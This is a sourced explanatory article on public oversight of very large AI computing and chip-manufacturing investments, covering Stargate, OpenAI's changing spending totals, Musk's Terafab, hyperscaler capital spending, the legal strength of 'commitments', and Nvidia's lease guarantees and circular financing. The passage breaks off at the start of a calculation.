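# Public oversight of very large private investments in AI computing and chip manufacturing

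## The plans, the sums and who oversees them

Public oversight of private investment in AI computing consists of the laws, regulators and elected bodies through which a society can examine, set conditions on or block company spending on chips, the factories that make them, the data centres that house them, and electricity. The subject is recent because such large investments are recent. In 2023 the whole semiconductor industry had sales of about $527 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*. Since then, individual companies have announced investment plans of about that size or several times larger.

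Companies call most of these promises to buy, build, lease or finance capacity "commitments", whether or not a court would enforce them. A commitment may be a signed contract, a plain announcement or a letter of intent, in which the parties state that they plan to make a deal, usually without binding themselves to it.

### From money to computing power

An AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT needs computing power to train it on large amounts of data and to run it whenever somebody uses it. Both jobs consist of huge numbers of simple calculations, which specialised chips carry out side by side. More chips let a developer train a larger system in the same time, or serve more people.

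Nvidia, the American company that sells most of these processors, designs them and pays others, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them in fabs, factories that produce chips on discs of silicon called wafers. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design chips and leave the manufacturing to others, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024). So a company that spends a billion dollars on chips is placing orders rather than building a fab. TSMC, Samsung or Intel adds a fab if it expects enough such orders for years ahead. An advanced fab cost $20 billion to $30 billion in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

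The finished chips go into data centres, where several companies usually share the cost. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the machines inside and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Each of the eight buildings holds, or will hold, 50,000 Nvidia chips. On-site gas generators and the public grid supply the electricity. Oracle's spending on the machines counts as capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets. OpenAI pays to use them over several years and records these payments as a running cost, so the same chips appear in both companies' figures.

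Builders measure a data centre by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt, or a billion watts, is enough for roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Some companies count only the power that reaches the computers, while others count the power for the whole site, including cooling. For a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 gigawatts on the narrower measure, and Epoch AI estimates about 2 gigawatts on the wider one. A gigawatt usually costs $40 billion to $50 billion. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the price above $40 billion in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*.

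### Altman's chip factories, 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking money for chips before the figure that made the project famous appeared. Ludlow and colleagues reported in Bloomberg on 20 January 2024, citing unnamed people, that he wanted to finance a worldwide network of chip factories with established manufacturers as partners, because he expected a shortage of AI chips late in the decade. He had spoken to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The talks with G42 alone concerned $8 billion to $10 billion.

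In February The Wall Street Journal, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that he sought $5 trillion to $7 trillion. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the plan, investors would finance the fabs, TSMC or similar companies would run them, power companies would build plants to supply them with electricity, and OpenAI would promise to be a large customer. Nobody specified how many fabs would be built, where, or over what period. Chipmakers worldwide expected to spend about $97 billion on fab equipment that year, so even $5 trillion would equal about fifty years of spending at that rate. Tom's Hardware assumed that the sum included power plants and other infrastructure.

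Altman defended the ambition without confirming the $7 trillion figure. He told critics on the social network X that they could write newsletters about failure or "grind to help secure our collective future". *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports this reply alongside their objections. The investor Sam Lessin had dismissed the figure as showmanship. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face worried about the water and minerals the programme would consume, and the psychologist Gary Marcus asked how anyone could be sure enough of one technology to commit so much to it so early.

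The New York Times reported, from new sources, that Altman had floated the figure and by September had lowered it to hundreds of billions. OpenAI denied ever considering multitrillion-dollar projects, as Meyer (2024) noted in Fortune. The best-known number in this history therefore comes from anonymous accounts that the company disputes, and no investor appears to have publicly pledged money towards it.

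### Stargate, 2025 to 2026

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison joined President Trump at the White House to announce the Stargate project. The Information, a technology news service, had first reported on the project in March 2024, according to *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* in The Christian Science Monitor. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres and related infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The other shareholders were Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. Although the partners were still finalising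 agreements, Trump said more firmly that the company "will invest $500 billion at least", as quoted by Just Security.

OpenAI's wording also became firmer. On 23 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) named five more sites and wrote of securing "the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January". The January announcement had described an intention and given no figure in gigawatts. The new sites brought OpenAI's total planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, with over $400 billion of investment over three years. The largest part was a July agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts and more than $300 billion over five years.

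OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), dated 29 April, announced that the company had already passed its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) made clear that this capacity was under contract. Twelve days earlier, Epoch AI had found 0.6 gigawatts running, all of it in Abilene, out of more than 9 gigawatts planned at seven American sites. The total had also come to include capacity from outside the original venture. According to The Decoder, 2 of the latest 3 gigawatts came from Amazon, which was not one of the original partners.

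According to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had by then in practice abandoned the venture for large separate deals, and it described Stargate as an "umbrella" for its computing strategy. Citing the same report, the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) wrote that these deals, with Oracle, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, CoreWeave and Cerebras among others, together exceeded $1 trillion. OpenAI had also given up an expansion at Abilene and a site at Narvik in Norway, and Microsoft took over capacity at both. Exame wrote that the British project was cancelled, but OpenAI said it was "pausing" the project until regulation and energy costs improved, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). These changes do not amount to a reduction in scale. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank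 company, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). That site would be about as large as the seven sites Epoch AI had surveyed combined.

### OpenAI's changing total

As the deals accumulated, people began to add them up. In September 2025 The Information reported that Altman had set staff a goal of 250 gigawatts within about eight years. It multiplied that goal by $50 billion a gigawatt to reach $12.5 trillion, the highest of the totals. The goal is an aspiration, and nobody at OpenAI has presented the journalist's figure as a budget.

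Altman's own total was smaller. On 29 October 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts with a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. Total cost of ownership normally means the purchase price plus the cost of running the equipment over its life. Within the next week, the investor Brad Gerstner asked him on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to so much spending. Altman replied that revenue was well above that and that OpenAI was betting on steep growth, according to Ma (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*. A week after the X post, he said the total covered the next eight years, Reuters reported.

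On 20 February 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported, citing one anonymous person, that OpenAI was now telling investors it would spend about $600 billion by 2030. This looked like a cut of more than half from the earlier $1.4 trillion. Yet *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (Converge Digest, 2026) reported that in April the company was still aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 1.9 available in 2025. If the capacity target stayed the same while planned spending fell, then OpenAI expected much cheaper equipment, other companies would carry more of the cost, or the two sums measured different things. The last seems likely to explain a good part of the gap, since the $600 billion stops in 2030 and the $1.4 trillion ran some three years further.

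The total rose again in July 2026. A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal, and that the Financial Times obtained, put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, alongside forecasts of revenue and cash burn. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the February figure of $600 billion covered "compute" alone, so part of the increase may reflect a broader definition.

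Outsiders have tried to count the contracts. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German market report of 5 December 2026, lists OpenAI's commitments as $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, and about $20 billion each to CoreWeave and Cerebras. Many of these amounts are upper limits, according to the report. The list omits AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, which partly explains why Exame's total was higher. A contract tracker in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives $671.5 billion for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of Claude. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, while OpenAI has no public filing. The tracker is a minor source, but its Anthropic entries draw on the S-1.

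### Terafab, 2026

Elon Musk has taken up a plan that Altman dropped, to build the chip factories themselves. On 21 March 2026 he presented Terafab, a joint project of his companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Its goal is to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power, a hundred times the capacity of the original Stargate plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk gave no timetable. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026) gave the first price as about $25 billion in its text and $20 billion in its headline.

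Later sums are larger and better documented. Planning documents put the cost at $55 billion at first and up to $119 billion with later extensions, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A first phase of $16.8 billion started in October in Grimes County, Texas, and the construction-data firm Dodge ranked it as the largest non-residential project to begin in the United States that month. Musk now aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, a date he called "very aggressive", according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. The full $119 billion would buy only four to six advanced fabs at 2024 prices.

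### What the hyperscalers spend in a year

The companies actually spending the most are the hyperscalers, the few firms that run the largest cloud computing services. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the spending forecasts that four of them gave with their third-quarter results at the end of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. Together they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the more than $640 billion they forecast in January. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other suppliers delivered capacity late.

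Amazon's $77.3 billion was the largest quarterly figure, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. The Financial Times put Amazon's figure slightly lower, at $75.8 billion, and the total for all four companies at $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

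### Why the sums do not compare

| Date | Plan | Sum | Period | What it covers | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Altman's fabs | $5–7 trillion | None given | Fabs, probably power plants too | Leak, disputed by OpenAI (Tom's Hardware) |
| Jan 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion | 4 years | AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the US | Company statement (OpenAI) |
| Sept 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle | Over $300 billion | 5 years | Up to 4.5 GW | Company statement (OpenAI) |
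| Oct–Nov 2025 | OpenAI's total | About $1.4 trillion | 8 years | Cost of owning about 30 GW | Altman's posts on X (PYMNTS, Reuters) |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI's total | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Computing power | Leak (Ghaffary) |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's total | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | Leaked presentation (Stan) |
| Oct 2026 | Terafab, first phase | $16.8 billion | None given | Construction in Grimes County | Construction data (Origo) |
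| Oct 2026 | Four hyperscalers | $720–740 billion | 2026 | All capital expenditure | Forecasts with company results (Fitzgerald) |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic's contracts | $671.5 billion | Varies by contract | Contracts at face value, including upper limits | Tracker using a securities filing (AIStockWire) |
| Dec 2026 | OpenAI's contracts | Over $730 billion | Mostly 5 to 8 years | Five suppliers, often upper limits | Press tally (*730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*) |

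The totals are confusing mostly because they cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year. Over the five years from 2026, $600 billion is $120 billion a year and $856 billion is $171 billion a year. Actual spending will be uneven, and the totals cover different categories. Still, the July total of $856 billion implies almost the same yearly rate as the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had supposedly abandoned.

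Adding the rows together is more misleading than comparing them, because a total would count much of the same capacity twice. When Microsoft builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, for example, the building appears in Microsoft's capital expenditure and the rent in OpenAI's contracts. The sums above also mix contract limits and forecasts with money already spent, and only the hyperscalers' quarterly spending is in the last category.

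### Who can examine a plan, and when

An announcement by itself obliges no American agency to look at a plan. Altman's trillions and the first Stargate statement needed nobody's approval. Public bodies come in when a company takes some further step:

- **A securities filing** brings in the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets.
- **A loan from a bank or an insurer** brings in the supervisors of that lender, such as the Federal Reserve.
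- **A merger or the purchase of a large stake** brings in competition authorities and, if the buyer is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.
- **A request for a subsidy or guarantee** brings in the government that would pay. Texas has promised SpaceX $30 million for Terafab, according to Origo.
- **An export of advanced chips** can bring in the US Commerce Department.
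- **A grid connection** brings in the utility, the grid operator and the state's electricity regulator.
- **A building or pollution permit** brings in local councils and environmental agencies. In November 2026 Texas permitted 620 gas engines, about 2.6 gigawatts, for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, as Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reported.

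Legislators can ask questions without waiting for any of these. In early 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI about its commitments, but companies do not have to answer a letter from a single senator.

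## What a commitment legally binds a company to

How reliable a commitment is depends on what the company owes under it and how the company can get out of it. The word "commitment" covers at least seven arrangements, which the table lists from weakest to firmest. The order is a general guide, because the wording of a particular contract can make it weaker or firmer than its position suggests.

| Form | Who owes what | When | Usual ways out |
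|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Nobody owes anything under a contract | Never | The company changes its plans |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing beyond further talks | Until a final contract replaces it | Either side declines to sign |
| Option | One side must perform if the other asks | When the holder uses the option | The holder lets it lapse |
| Equity paid in stages | An investor buys shares in instalments | As each condition comes true | A condition fails |
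| Take-or-pay cloud contract | A customer pays for agreed capacity, used or not | Once the supplier delivers | Late delivery or missing finance |
| Long lease | A tenant pays rent, often for 15 or 20 years | Once the building is ready | Termination clauses |
| Guarantee | A third party covers a loss if someone else fails | After that failure | Caps, conditions, early release |

Here, a firm commitment is one that is hard to leave, however likely it is to cost money. A cloud customer will almost certainly pay something, while a guarantor may never pay anything. But once the party it guaranteed has failed, the guarantor has few ways out.

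### Announcements and letters of intent

A company that announces an investment keeps the right to change its mind, as the Stargate partners did. Companies often state this in the legal small print. When Nvidia (2026) announced its support for the Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing, it began the headline with "NVIDIA Guarantees", but warned in the closing paragraph that the release's forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance". It also disclaimed any duty to update them unless the law requires it. Separate contracts with the landlord bind Nvidia in Ohio.

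Nvidia's earlier plan to invest in OpenAI never reached that stage. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion to support at least 10 gigawatts of data centres. Within days, Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 billion investment, without the "up to". "It was never a commitment," Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, told reporters in Taipei in February 2026, as quoted by Fortune (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that sum, and Nvidia would do so "one step at a time".

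OpenAI was raising money from several investors when Huang was asked whether Nvidia would put in $100 billion. He answered "No, no, nothing like that", but said Nvidia's investment would probably be its largest ever, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in 2026. No public document suggests that OpenAI could have claimed the other $70 billion. Even a binding contract for "up to" $100 billion would have set only a maximum, unless it also named a minimum.

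In August 2026 Nvidia signed larger preliminary agreements with several large investment firms and banks, which are to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. These were memorandums of understanding, which work much like letters of intent. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) warned shareholders that these arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements".

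### Options and shares bought in stages

An option binds only the party that grants it. Nvidia has an option to extend its financial support at the Ohio campus to about 3.8 gigawatts beyond the first phase. Because Nvidia alone decides whether to use it, the campus's owner and tenant cannot count on the additional support.

Warrants give their holder the right to buy shares, but not an obligation to do so. SB Energy, which is developing the Ohio campus, gave OpenAI warrants as part of a package that made OpenAI the main tenant of another site, in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy valued them at $3.6 billion when it issued them in January 2026 and at $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent and will subtract their cost from its rental income once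 the leases begin.

An investor that agrees to buy equity in stages is obliged to buy only if certain conditions are met first. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia had promised $25 billion of further investments in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, "subject to certain contingencies". It expected to pay $18 billion of this by the end of January 2027.

Nvidia's two deals with SB Energy on 17 August 2026 show how much the conditions matter. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a close reading of the companies' securities filings, reports that Nvidia paid $1.5 billion that day for shares it will receive later. If SB Energy sells shares to the public, that money converts at 90% of the offer price, into shares worth about $1.67 billion at the full price. Nvidia also agreed to buy about $1.5 billion of shares at the full offer price, but only if SB Energy raises at least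 $1.5 billion by selling new shares, and this agreement lapses on 15 May 2027. SB Energy is considering delaying its share sale until December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. If the sale slips past that date in May, Nvidia can keep the second $1.5 billion without breaking the agreement.

### Cloud contracts

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, which gives the supplier a predictable income to borrow against. Nvidia, though a supplier, has made a similar commitment to its customer CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. Under a $6.3 billion order, Nvidia must pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. CoreWeave can therefore buy more Nvidia chips with less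 fear that they will stand idle.

In the spring and summer of 2026 Nvidia made similar agreements, typically for six years and worth $36 billion in all, with a number of smaller cloud companies that buy its equipment. Nvidia promises to rent capacity on that equipment. The cloud companies may stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers more, but Nvidia has no matching right to leave. Its obligation shrinks only as other customers, or its own researchers, use the capacity. Nvidia may therefore owe very little if demand is strong and most of the $36 billion if it is weak.

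AI developers usually negotiate better exit terms. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a $45 billion contract to rent space on a West Virginia campus planned by Nscale, a British cloud company. Anthropic can leave if Nscale has not arranged the financing by a set deadline, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*, and Nscale had not yet secured the money to build or equip the first building. Yet the contract makes up more than 40% of the $103 billion backlog of future revenue that Nscale reports.

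Commitments to suppliers can also be flexible. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026. In some cases, Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust these agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost it money.

### The Ohio leases

The campus in Pike County, Ohio, is partly on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, and its development involves the federal government and Japanese funding. SB Energy will build, own and run the data centres, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. Published sizes for the campus differ because some count the 10 gigawatts of new power generation and others count the computing equipment it will supply, which is about 8 gigawatts. Nvidia's guarantees cover leases for 4.25 of those 8 gigawatts.

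The tenant of the first building is Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate, and another OpenAI company, OpenAI Global, guarantees its lease, according to Perera. SB Energy has to deliver a finished building before it can collect rent. Latitude Media reported that when SB Energy applied in September 2026 to sell shares, it had no data centre in operation and had not begun construction in Ohio. It still counted $439 billion of backlog, $430 billion of it from data centres and most of it rent on buildings that do not yet exist.

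The tenant can also leave in some circumstances, since Nvidia's filing mentions OpenAI terminating a lease under the lease's own terms. A lease constrains the tenant only if the landlord is willing to enforce it. OpenAI owns part of its landlord, SB Energy, which described itself as "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both tenant and investor, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*. SB Energy has warned prospective shareholders that its board may face conflicts of interest in enforcing its rights against OpenAI.

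OpenAI lacks an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default, so its promise to pay rent for 20 years is weak security for lenders. Hoffman (2026) writes in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* that Nvidia is essentially lending its own rating to OpenAI. SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, similarly credited Nvidia's participation with helping to obtain investment-grade financing.

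### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion. According to BTW Media, it would have backed OpenAI's lease and the construction debt, but not the chips. The companies were also discussing up to $350 billion of finance for chip purchases. Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on the news, and that by 14 August the guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion. The contracts signed on 17 August capped the guarantee at $105 billion, for roughly half the campus.

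The type of promise also changed when Nvidia signed residual-value guarantees, under which it covers the shortfall if the buildings are worth less than an agreed minimum. *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* (Dina, 2026) compares this to a car lease, where somebody promises what the car will be worth when it is returned.

Nvidia describes its support as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments" along with a residual value. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, the filed contract calculates the guaranteed minimum value from the costs of the data centre, its power and its transmission lines. The guaranteed sum therefore represents more than the price of an empty building, and the distinction between backing the buildings and backing the rent is less sharp than Dina's title implies.

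Each of the nine buildings has its own guarantee, and nothing is due on any of them yet. A guarantee generally starts when the building is ready and its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first to start in its 2029 financial year, which begins at the end of January 2028. The total amount guaranteed rises as buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays rent. Until a building opens, whoever finances its construction bears the risk that SB Energy never finishes it.

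### What happens after a default

Two events can trigger a payment: OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or it fails to make payments under a lease. Nvidia's main payment would come only at the end of a long procedure:

1. The landlord sends the tenant a default notice, with a copy to Nvidia.
2. The tenant has a period in which to pay. Nvidia then has a period of its own, and the landlord must accept its money as if the tenant had paid. Nvidia may decline. The public copy of the contract has the length of both periods blacked out.
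3. If the default stands, Nvidia checks the claim and may choose how to respond.
4. The landlord looks for a new tenant at the same price and, failing that, a buyer.
5. Nvidia pays what is still missing, up to the cap.

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) lists five options for Nvidia in the third step: take over the lease itself, have the landlord find another tenant, run a sale, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while paying specified project costs. Delay could be valuable in a short slump, because Nvidia could pay the running costs and wait for rents to recover.

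Nvidia described the final payment as "generally equal" to the shortfall, in a filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). As a formula:

**payment = min(C, max(0, G − R))**

G is the guaranteed minimum value of the lease, R is the amount the landlord recovers from a new tenant or a buyer, and C is what remains of the $105 billion cap after earlier payments. The inner maximum means that Nvidia never pays a negative amount, so under this formula the landlord keeps any surplus. The actual contract is more complicated and includes a discount rate that affects the calculation of the landlord's equity and return.

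In an invented example, the guaranteed minimum value is $60 billion and the landlord recovers $35 billion by reletting. If the full $105 billion cap is still available, Nvidia pays the $25 billion shortfall. If payments on other buildings had already used $90 billion of the cap, Nvidia would pay only the remaining $15 billion, and the landlord and its lenders would lose the other $10 billion. If the landlord had instead recovered $65 billion by reletting, Nvidia would pay nothing.

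The cap is therefore the most Nvidia could lose. It is a poor estimate of the likely loss, which depends on G and R. In its 17 August filing, Nvidia disclosed the cap but not the guaranteed minimum values.

Nvidia's payments also don't necessarily go to whoever owns the building at the time. Perera points to a clause that lets a landlord sell a building with its lease but keep the right to the payments, if the buyer waives that right in writing. In his hypothetical example of an $80 million loan, the buyer's bank recovers $75 million with the waiver and $80 million without it, although Nvidia pays $10 million either way. None of the filings he examined mentions a landlord using the clause.

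### When the guarantee would cost most

State of AI argues that R is likely to be lowest when the landlord needs a new tenant. OpenAI is one of the largest users of AI chips. If it failed because people were spending less on AI than expected, other developers would be cutting back too, and lenders would be wary of the whole industry. SB Energy would then need tenants for several gigawatts in rural Ohio, and no one has ever had to relet a purpose-built AI campus of that size.

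Suppose the landlord in the invented case could recover 55 of the guaranteed 60 in good times, but only 20 in a slump. Nvidia's payment would then rise from 5 to 40, just as the slump reduced orders for its chips and shrank its main business. Nvidia would face both losses because it has guaranteed one of its own customers. An ordinary insurer avoids this position by insuring risks unrelated to its own income.

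In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay Nvidia published on 17 August, Huang argues that another tenant could take over the capacity. He says Nvidia's chips run many kinds of software and are widely used, so cloud providers, other AI developers or ordinary businesses could move in, and the site could house several generations of chips. There is some support for this, since Microsoft took the planned capacity that OpenAI gave up at Abilene and in Norway. But every large company was short of computing power at the time, so this shows only that reletting works when one tenant drops out of a strong market.

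So the size of the risk depends mostly on why OpenAI would fail. If a rival such as Anthropic or Google took its customers, the rival would need data centres and R might be close to G. If overall demand for AI fell short of expectations, R could be far lower. Both are possible over 20 years, and the second should worry Nvidia's shareholders and the campus's lenders.

Nvidia accepts the risk in exchange for sales. With limited exceptions, the campus will use only Nvidia's equipment, and Huang estimated that each generation installed in the first phase could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. In the quarter to 26 July, operating profit in Nvidia's computing and networking business was about 71% of revenue. At that rate, a single generation would produce operating profit at least equal to the entire cap. This somewhat overstates Nvidia's gain from the deal, since OpenAI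 would probably have bought many of those chips for other sites anyway.

OpenAI has also agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid". State of AI dismisses this as a promise that falls due only when OpenAI cannot keep it. That is nearly right if OpenAI is insolvent, because Nvidia would then be one creditor among many and, unless it held security, would receive the same fraction of what it was owed as the others. If Nvidia had paid 25 in the invented case, and creditors like it received 20 cents on the dollar, it would get 5 back.

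The reimbursement clause protects Nvidia if OpenAI chooses to stop paying rent, but gives it little protection if OpenAI goes bankrupt. A solvent OpenAI might decide to stop paying for a site it no longer wants, particularly since the tenant is a separate affiliate. It would gain little, because it would then owe Nvidia whatever Nvidia had paid the landlord.

The guarantee on each building can end after 20 years of the lease, when OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms, after certain other customary events, or when OpenAI achieves "a satisfactory credit rating". The guarantee thus substitutes for a rating that OpenAI does not have. Once OpenAI gets one, the landlord relies on OpenAI alone. Nvidia's quarterly report describes this as termination and does not mention the guarantee resuming if the rating later falls.

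By 17 November 2026 Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees, but the Ohio contracts had raised its maximum exposure from $3.5 billion, for guarantees to smaller cloud companies, to $108.5 billion.

### Circular financing

Circular financing means that a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. An invented example, again in billions of dollars, shows the flow:

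1. Nvidia pays OpenAI 10 for new shares.
2. OpenAI pays the 10 to a cloud company for computing capacity.
3. The cloud company spends the 10 on Nvidia chips.
4. Nvidia reports 10 of sales.

Nvidia has its cash back, minus the cost of making the chips, which would be about 3 at the cost level of its computing business in mid-2026. It reports a profit of about 7 and owns shares for which it paid 10. If the shares keep their value, Nvidia has made a good sale. If they become worthless, it has given the chips away and lost the 3 it spent making them, despite having earlier reported a profit.

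A guarantee can have a similar effect without any cash leaving Nvidia. Lenders finance the data centre because Nvidia guarantees part of the risk, and the tenant then fills the building with Nvidia's chips. In Ohio, Nvidia has also invested in both the landlord and the tenant. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in early 2026 (Basil, 2026, *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*). OpenAI also holds the warrants that reduce its rent in Texas.

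Critics say these loops, in which a chipmaker's investments come back to it as chip sales, make demand for chips look larger than it is. In *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, Kahn (2025) asked how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. Hong made the same point about the Ohio project, saying that a dominant chipmaker is helping to pay for buildings that create demand for its chips, and that the project will test whether AI can earn enough revenue from outside the industry to justify the spending.

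Huang denied in his August essay that the Ohio deal was circular financing, writing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." He compared the guarantee to Nvidia's practice of reserving scarce components years ahead. Fortune reported in 2025 his broader claim that use of AI would keep demand growing, because models give better answers when they reason for longer, which takes more computing power. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Hong that it expected to use the Ohio capacity "to meet growing demand for advanced AI".

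Huang is right that OpenAI pays the rent, as long as all goes well. But part of OpenAI's money comes from investors, including Nvidia, and critics also asked whose credit made the lease possible. Nvidia supports their concern in its own quarterly report, where it writes that cloud companies and AI developers "currently lack the ability" to secure long-term contracts and investment-grade financing, and that it offers guarantees to address this. Without such support, some of these customers would buy fewer chips or buy them later.

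It is harder to tell how much this inflates Nvidia's sales. At the end of July 2026 Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments, while its revenue in the preceding six months alone was $178 billion. Even if every dollar invested had come back as an order, most of its sales over the past few years would have come from elsewhere. In the latest quarter, about 55% of its data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers. They can generally borrow on their own credit, but their demand is not entirely independent of supplier financing, since Microsoft and Amazon build partly to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures are consistent with supplier financing accounting for a minority of Nvidia's past sales, but it could support a larger share of future ones, especially if the $500 billion financing plan goes ahead. Nvidia may also provide limited residual-value support for some of those projects.

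Investors have pushed for restraint. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had taken over as interim chief executive five days earlier, said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar*. By then Nvidia was in talks over another residual-value guarantee, for Nscale's campus in West Virginia. According to The News International, the proposal is that Nvidia would step in temporarily if Nscale missed its construction payments, and would help find a buyer and a tenant. That would expose Nvidia before the building was finished, a risk it avoided in Ohio.

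## Whether the chip factories can be built

Almost every commitment described so far depends on someone making the chips. Musk's Terafab project aims to make one terawatt of chips a year, a goal specific enough to check with arithmetic. Bernstein, an investment research firm, checked it in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* describes Bernstein's method and reworks part of it.

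### From a terawatt to a bill

The calculation has five steps.

1. Convert the target into racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Bernstein considered racks drawing between 120 and 600 kilowatts. At 600 kilowatts, a terawatt fills about 1.7 million racks a year.
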